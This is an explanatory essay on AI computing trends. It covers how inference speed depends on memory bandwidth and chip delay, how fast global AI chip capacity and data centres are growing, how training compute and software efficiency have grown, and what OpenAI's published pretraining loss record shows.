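At the rack's peak speed, the arithmetic takes only about a hundred-thousandth of each step. Each token uses only 32 billion of Kimi's weights, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the rack can do those 64 billion operations in 0.09 microseconds. Doubling the chips' FLOP/s would therefore make no noticeable difference to a single user. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the speed from 127 to 155 steps a second, and even infinite bandwidth would raise it only to 200. The split between bandwidth and delay is uncertain, because the 30% also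 accounts for some of the time that chips spend exchanging data.

The rack can use its spare computing capacity to serve more users, because each time it reads the weights, it can apply them to many users' tokens. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for short requests, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, total output keeps rising until about 870 users share a rack. With 25,000 tokens of input, it stops rising at about 130 users. Higher throughput therefore mostly produces more and cheaper tokens, while each user's tokens arrive slightly more slowly as more users share the rack.

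Spreading the weights over more chips shortens the reading, since each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network, which takes longer the more of them there are. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simplified formula for the time per token on *n* chips:

*t*(*n*) = 2*a*(√*n* − 1) + *R*/*n*

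Here *R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The delay *a* is the time a signal takes to travel from one chip to the next, multiplied by the number of times the chips must combine results for each token. For Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion 16-bit weights, running on H100 chips, *R* is 42 milliseconds and *a* is 0.32 milliseconds. The formula gives 24 tokens a second for one chip (ignoring that the model would not fit in its memory), 155 for eight chips and about 234 for 26. With a hundred chips the speed falls to about 160, because the extra coordination takes more time than the faster reading saves.

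The best number of chips is (*R*/*a*)^(2/3), and the shortest possible time per token is roughly 3 × *a*^(2/3) × *R*^(1/3). Doubling the memory bandwidth therefore makes the model only about 26% faster, while halving the delay makes it about 59% faster.

In Erdil's fuller model, which includes the time needed to start each operation, the maximum speed for a single user rose only modestly over three generations of chips. Running Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the V100 of 2017 would reach 105 tokens a second, the A100 132 and the H100 152. That is a gain of 45% in five years, while 16-bit throughput per chip grew eightfold. These maximums are calculated, but even the simplified formula came within a factor of two of the fastest speeds providers achieved on Nvidia chips in 2024.

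Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit of one token per step. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step and keeps those before the first mistake. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, five guesses yield an average of 3.4 tokens per step, and adding more guesses can't raise the average above five. Epoch AI estimates that the best methods make generation about three times faster, which would take Kimi from 127 to about 380 tokens a second.

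### Speeds on offer in 2026

Most users get much less than that. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's spot checks found several leading models running at between 30 and 60 tokens a second. *GPT-6 Astra*, a catalogue page from the cloud company Vercel, lists 47 for OpenAI's model of that name. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024) calculated about 50 for the large models of the time, so standard speed has barely changed in nearly three years. This may be partly because models have grown. By Erdil's rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model with four times as many weights runs half as fast. Providers also gain more from serving many people cheaply than from serving each one quickly.

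The same model can run much faster on some hardware than on others. Kimi K2.6 is a useful example because many companies run it. Cerebras makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer, so the model's weights can sit in fast memory on the processor and fewer signals have to travel off it. Cerebras reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi on this hardware at 981 tokens a second. This was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times that of the median provider, which implies about 146 tokens a second for the GPU cloud and 43 for the median provider.

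OpenAI now sells such speeds for its own models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware for selected customers in August, at up to 750 tokens a second, or 14 times the standard speed. An Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra followed in October, running on ordinary Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), writing for Nvidia in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that this mode is up to eight times as fast as the standard one, which would be about 375 tokens a second. Harris credits better software, some of which OpenAI's own models helped to write. Giving each user a larger share of the machine probably helped too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a separate Fast mode at twice the applicable rates.

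Chips designed to cut delay are faster still. Ordinary chips have to synchronise and settle which transfer goes first before they send data to each other. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system avoids this by scheduling every transfer among its 256 processors, down to the clock cycle, before the work begins. Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B. This supports Erdil's view that delay matters more than bandwidth. An earlier Groq chip had 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, but Erdil found it generally only two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based service. However, Gemma 4 31B fits in the new system's 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory, while Kimi's weights would need four times as much.

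Generating tokens faster speeds up only part of a programming agent's work, because the agent also runs tests and waits for other software. If those steps take half its time, Amdahl's law implies that the agent would finish the job only about 1.8 times as fast with a model eight times as fast.

The fast modes do not yet amount to an exponential trend, because they result from a one-time switch from hardware and settings chosen for low cost to ones chosen for low delay. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that many more such gains remain. It suggests that a programming task that took a Cerebras system 1,500 milliseconds might be done in 10. Engineers could, for example, build the weights into the chip's wiring or use a larger vocabulary so that each token carries more text. The 150-fold gain is a guess, and a chip with fixed weights loses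 much of its value when a better model comes out.

### Neurons and transistors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat Bostrom's comparison of clock cycles with nerve impulses in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about the danger of superintelligent AI. They write that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. If the work of one nerve impulse took 1,000 transistor operations, a machine with today's transistors could think 10,000 times faster than a human (10⁹/(10³ × 10²)).

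Erdil had criticized this kind of comparison before the book came out, arguing that nothing useful happens within one clock cycle. On an A100, fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs about 200 of these in a row for each token, which accounts for the 50 tokens a second. Erdil prefers to compare total operations per second, and estimates that one H100 roughly matches a human brain on that measure.

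The newest systems are faster than Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, but the reasoning behind it still holds. Erdil equated that speed with about 20 words a second, while a quick typist manages perhaps one. At 750 tokens a second, a leading model writes about 300 times faster than the typist. That is still far below 10,000 times, and writing speed is only a rough proxy for speed of thought.

Other critics object that the book underrates neurons. A neuron combines signals from roughly a thousand connections, so they argue that imitating one impulse may take millions of transistor switches, not a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, that their 1,000 is the number of operations performed in a row, and that any number of transistors can switch at the same time. They would be surprised if a neuron's decision to fire needed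 a chain of well over a thousand. Their answer is plausible, because adding a thousand signals in pairs takes only ten rounds and a floating-point multiplication takes about eight clock cycles, well within 1,000 cycles.

But that many parallel circuits would need an enormous amount of silicon. In a comment on Erdil's article, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that giving each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times the silicon in an H100. The resulting machine might run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a network with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock could not synchronize the whole network at more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer proposed using many smaller chips, each with its own clock. The clocks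 could then stay fast, but signals between distant chips would still take just as long.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics permits, and Erdil describes what existing chips and models do, so both can be right. Neither position supports the idea that the speed advantage is growing exponentially. Transistors already switched billions of times a second in 2005, so the ratio in the book is about the same now as it was then.

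## How fast is the world's total AI computing capacity growing?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar is growing about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold and accounts for more than half of the increase. These figures come from Epoch AI, which infers sales largely from company accounts because nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips.

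### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI computing power, reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter but rarely how many chips it sold. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an average price based on press reports and analysts' estimates. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes about $23 billion to the B300, the chip inside Nvidia's GB300 systems. At roughly $43,000 each, that makes 541,000 chips. A B300 can perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

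The other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue. It estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's margin to the cost of the parts. Epoch AI relies on one company disclosure and the size of the data centres that house the chips for Amazon's Trainium, and on outside analysts' figures for Huawei.

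Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is close for an estimate based on revenue and guessed prices. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. For most individual chips, the upper end of its 90% interval is about twice the lower end.

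### What the count leaves out

Sales figures overstate how much computing capacity is running, because chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running, and if it takes two, only about 12 million. The lag has little effect on the growth rate, because a constant delay shifts the curve later without changing its slope.

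Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but they are a small part of it while sales grow this fast. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year and every chip is scrapped after four years, scrapped chips make up 1/2.5⁴ of all chips ever sold, or under 3%. Their share would be much larger if sales stopped growing.

Smuggling distorts estimates of each country's computing capacity more than estimates of the world total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Nvidia's revenue includes chips wherever they end up, so the world total should still include most of the smuggled ones, but estimates of China's share could be too low.

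The data omits some chipmakers, including Cerebras and the in-house chip programmes of Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI thinks their chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

A change in coverage distorts the trend more. The January 2026 data include Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late 2022, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Those three supplied about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, so their addition alone makes sales appear to jump by a third in that quarter. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal because the three companies made up less than 10% of production, which is true of the cumulative total but not of that quarter's sales.

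### From 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the rate had been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for the new H100.

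Most of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from the choice of window. Nvidia's sales are the best series for testing this because the January data cover them for the whole period. A line through the complete quarters from spring 2022 to autumn 2025 gives growth of 3.3-fold a year for Nvidia alone, the same as the published figure for all makers. (A line for all makers over the same quarters gives about 3.9-fold, inflated by the change in coverage.) Starting the line in 2024 gives 2.7-fold from the same data, so dropping 2022 and 2023 accounts for roughly 70% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from quarters added since January and any revisions to the older ones.

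The January figure was therefore a fair average for a period that contained one extraordinary year, but a poor guide to later growth. Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies sales by 119, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies them by 39. Even if the January interval was right, four-year growth could be anywhere from 53-fold to 283-fold.

Over a longer period, 2023 looks like the exception. In an older series, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The recent rate is slightly higher, but the two series measure different things, because the older one adds up all the chips so far and leaves out Nvidia's competitors.

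### Why the total can outpace sales

In January Epoch AI described its 3.3-fold rate as the growth of total capacity, although that rate came from a line fitted to quarterly sales. The two rates agree only after sales have grown steadily for several years. After a surge in sales, the total grows faster than sales for a while because the capacity built up in earlier years is still small. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and the total grew about threefold.

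The table starts from the January estimates for 2024 and applies the 2.7-fold growth to get 2025. After that, it uses an assumed sales growth of 2.5-fold a year. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Sold in the year | Total sold since 2022 | Growth in sales | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | – | – |
| 2025 | 14 | 21 | 2.7-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 2026 (supposed) | 36 | 57 | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
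| 2027 (supposed) | 90 | 147 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

Sales may thus have already slowed even if total capacity "tripled last year". The newest estimate fits this path. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the growth of raw computing capacity at 2.6-fold in November 2026. If the total follows the table, it passed 40 million H100-equivalents in the summer of 2026.

### A slowdown or a lull?

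Epoch AI also found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia has begun to ship its new Rubin chips, but had booked no revenue from them by the end of its quarter in July 2026.

The test is unlikely to detect a moderate slowdown, because it covers only about ten quarters and sales vary widely from quarter to quarter. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is equivalent to 26% a quarter, but in the January data, sales rose by 43% in the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell chips arrived in volume, and by only 12% in the second.

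Growth has also slowed before without having reached a ceiling. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, as Nvidia moved from the A100 to the H100, the computing power of its sales rose by just 8%. It then grew sixfold in 2023. The move to Rubin may not bring a similar surge, since ChatGPT also contributed a lot to the growth in 2023.

Growth in a single quarter can be very different from growth over a year, as Google's chips show. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were more powerful. But the January data put Google's figure for the third quarter of 2025 at about 0.8 million, so growth over the year was 2.5-fold, no faster than the market. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,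 say the quarterly doubling helped sustain the overall rate.

The growth rate of new capacity has therefore fallen sharply once, after 2023, and has stayed roughly level since. Two clear declines in a row would be a warning sign, but the data do not show a second. The first full year of Rubin sales will be a much better test of whether growth is slowing again than the quarters just before it.

### The largest data centre

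Computing capacity at the biggest sites has grown faster than the world total. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The latest record-holder is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI and now part of SpaceX.

The table compares selected records and planned records with a line that starts at 100,000 in September 2024 and doubles every seven months.

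| Date | Data centre | H100-equivalents | Seven-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 640,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million | 1.3 million |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
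| November 2027, planned | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.5 million |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

The records kept up with the trend line or ran slightly ahead of it up to November 2026, but the known plans after that fall behind it. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is a factor of 2.5, or a doubling about every 11 months. To keep the old pace, Hyperion would have to reach its planned size by August 2027, or some site would have to reach nearly 6 million by January 2028.

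Owners can enlarge sites beyond what observers expect, and projects can also fall behind schedule. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.1 million for July, and by November it stood at 1.5 million. But a data centre of this size takes about two years to build, so most of what will be running in January 2028 should already be visibly under construction. A return to seven-month doublings by then looks unlikely.

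Slower growth in the size of the largest site would not by itself mean slower growth in total capacity, because companies can add just as many chips by building more sites of the same size. Colossus 1 held about 2% of the computing power sold worldwide when it became the largest site in 2024, and Colossus 2 holds between 3% and 4%. The size of the largest site matters mainly to developers who want to train one model in one place.

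### Who uses the capacity

Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips that China makes itself. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The leading AI developers' share of computing capacity is harder to estimate, because they often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

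| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable of the large ones, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power, 1.9 gigawatts, into a number of chips, using the mix of models that Nvidia had sold. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives almost the same number, 1.64 million chips. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and businesses such as advertising, which outsiders can only guess.

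The medians add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if chips take one quarter to install, and about half if they take two quarters. The rest serves smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and systems that most people would not consider frontier AI, such as those that choose posts for Instagram feeds.

The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the world total. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Part of such growth can come from moving chips from one user to another. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, which gave it some 300,000 H100-equivalents without adding to the world's supply. Both companies' spending is still rising steeply. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10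 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Some of the increase is due to higher prices, because the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026.

A group of developers can increase its computing capacity faster than the world total grows only until it holds all of that total. If the group starts with a share *s* and grows *h*-fold a year while the total grows *g*-fold, it reaches 100% after ln(1/*s*)/ln(*h*/*g*) years. In a May 2026 example, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold. They would then hold about 80% after nearly five years. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, as the October estimate suggests, they would reach 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028.

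Well before the leading developers' share of total capacity reached 100%, other buyers would bid against them for the remaining chips. After that, the leading developers' capacity could grow only as fast as the total. For the total to grow fourfold a year at the present rate of improvement in price-performance, spending on chips would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year, compared with 1.7 now.

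## How fast is the computing used to train the largest models growing, and does better software add to it?

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of AI chips sold is now growing about 2.5-fold a year. The best published estimates stop in mid-2025, and the largest data centres are not keeping up with fivefold growth. Better software also achieves more with each operation, which some researchers count as extra compute.

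### From tenfold to fivefold

In 2018, OpenAI compared AI systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in late 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. Faster chips explained part of the change, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most large runs used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 over the next two years.

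OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend was about to end. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But growth slowed long before spending on training reached that limit. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10²³. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year from there, it would have passed 10²⁹ FLOP by December 2023, about 3,000 times the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra.

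In 2024, Epoch AI therefore settled on an estimate of fourfold to fivefold growth a year. The computing used to train individual companies' top models grew at similar rates, about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta, so the trend does not simply reflect richer companies entering the field. Epoch AI now estimates that the figure for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, which means it doubles about every five months. The largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025.

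### How to estimate an unpublished number

If a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate how many operations the training took. In a language model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight for each token, so the total is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

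Otherwise the estimate has to be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI usually took that share to be a third. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10²⁵, but may have used the same leak.

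For AlexNet, where both methods work, their estimates differ by less than 10%. However, OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. When computing grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of two moves a model about five months along the trend. That matters little over a decade but a lot for judging whether growth slowed last year. Estimates for the newest models are also the least reliable, because the leading developers no longer publish the number of weights, the amount of data or the number of chips.

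### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Developers can increase the computing used in a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Chip speed at 16-bit precision has grown about 1.5-fold a year. If total computing grew fivefold a year, the number of chips must have grown about 2.4-fold a year.

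| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.4-fold | 53% |
| Faster chips | 1.5-fold | 26% |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 21% |

This split is rough because it ignores changes in numerical precision and in how well developers use their chips. Epoch AI attributes more of the growth to longer training runs, about a third of the total since 2018.

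Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose progress multiplies what a day of training achieves by a factor *G* each year, a run keeps the chips and methods it started with, and the finished model is due on a fixed date. A run of *L* years then achieves an amount proportional to *L* × *G*⁻ᴸ, which is largest when *L* = 1/ln *G*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so *G* is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. With a longer run, the developer would lose more from missed improvements than it would gain from the extra training time.

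Epoch AI's 90% interval for this limit on the length of training runs is 6 to 14 months. On the present trend, runs would reach it around May 2027, but the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. The limit also shortens as software progress speeds up. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the formula gives a limit of less than six months, and the longest runs may already have reached it.

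If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or 45-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. Epoch AI says developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. They would have to increase the number of chips in a run about 3.3-fold a year, up from 2.4-fold.

### Has the trend held since Grok 4?

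If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run even after Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana had reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2026.

OpenAI had already broken with the pattern in 2025. The two main stages of training a language model are pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Each earlier GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the last. Continuing that trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but Transformer reports that it used less than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier.

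One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and to serve users, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate. The other reason was that reinforcement learning could now improve a model with much less compute. GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size, and Josh You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

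The shortage of chips has since eased. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 200,000 of them would have been 12% of its capacity, down from 40%. Still, Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The fivefold trend passed that level around the end of 2025, so such a run would be at least a year behind the trend, although reinforcement learning could bring a model's total training compute to 10²⁷ FLOP sooner.

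The size of the largest data centres gives a rough idea of how much computing a training run could have used. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical run that uses a whole site for 90 days, at 16-bit precision and a third of peak speed.

| Start of run | Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Fivefold trend when the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
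| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 9.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |

In early 2026, a slightly longer run at one site could have stayed on the trend. By 2028, a 90-day run at the largest planned site would supply less than a quarter of the computing the trend requires. Even if training compute grew only fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, a run would need 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. Training at 8 bits could double the output, but only once. To stay on the trend much beyond 2027, developers would probably have to train one model across several large sites, which Transformer describes as less efficient.

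How much computing developers actually used to train their largest models in 2026 is much less clear. No training run is known to have passed Grok 4's, and that record will be eighteen months old in January 2027. A gap that long would normally count against continued growth, but a developer could have passed Grok 4 months ago without disclosing it. The lack of a known new record is therefore weak evidence that growth slowed, and the spare capacity is weak evidence that it continued.

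### Software as extra compute

Developers can also get a better model from the same number of operations. Genewein and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with a third of the operations, a developer's chips can do what previously took three times as many. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in hardware.

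Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down), assuming that software improves threefold a year. They regard tenfold as being at the lower end of published estimates. They call each factor uncertain, the hardware factor perhaps the least, and cite estimates for software that range from threefold to sixfold. With sixfold software gains, effective compute would grow 22.5-fold a year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 100,000, and 22.5-fold growth would multiply it by nearly 6 million.

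Part of the uncertainty comes from how people calculate the gain from software. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the software gain is 3.3-fold. But many new methods help more at larger scale. If the company used its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the result might match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. The two figures differ only because the company also increased its compute.

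The software factor therefore depends partly on the hardware factors, and it would probably shrink if hardware stopped growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because compute doesn't grow much between measurements. The effect is likely to be larger in comparisons that span many years of growth.

In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han (2026) found slower progress than threefold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* measures how much of the gain comes from better training text. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient,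 and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Methods that help only in large runs would hardly show up in this test, and neither would anything that companies keep secret.

Unpublished methods can make a large difference. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run cost around $500,000. At threefold a year, a 50-fold gain would take three and a half years, so the gap between developers can equal several years of average progress. An industry-wide software factor is an average and doesn't show these gaps.

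### The loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave outsiders a better view of how hardware and software combine. He argued that all developers should track this loss, and said OpenAI had hesitated to publish the figures because they show competitors where it stands.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a text. OpenAI measured this loss on a sample of its own code. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity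 and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. This means GPT-4 gave the right token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and the later model about 47%.

Pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

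Steady growth in compute should have made the loss fall by less each year. The usual scaling law has the form loss = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ, where *C* is effective compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *A* and *α* are constants. If *C* grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage, which is a smaller amount each time. If the scaling law held, the steeper fall means that OpenAI's effective compute in pretraining grew much faster in 2026 than before. The chart does not show whether this growth came from chips or software, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably in separating the two.

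gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing capacity to expand into. OpenAI's president had described the model of that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The chart fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it shows little difference among the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of nearly three years, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

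If 2026 was a year of catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. Loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year. The next models should help show which of the two readings is right. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI would reach from 0.76 in about half a year at the new pace, or in one to two years at the average pace.

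The bend could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes the loss per token even if the model predicts equally well. That change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the first line look too flat.

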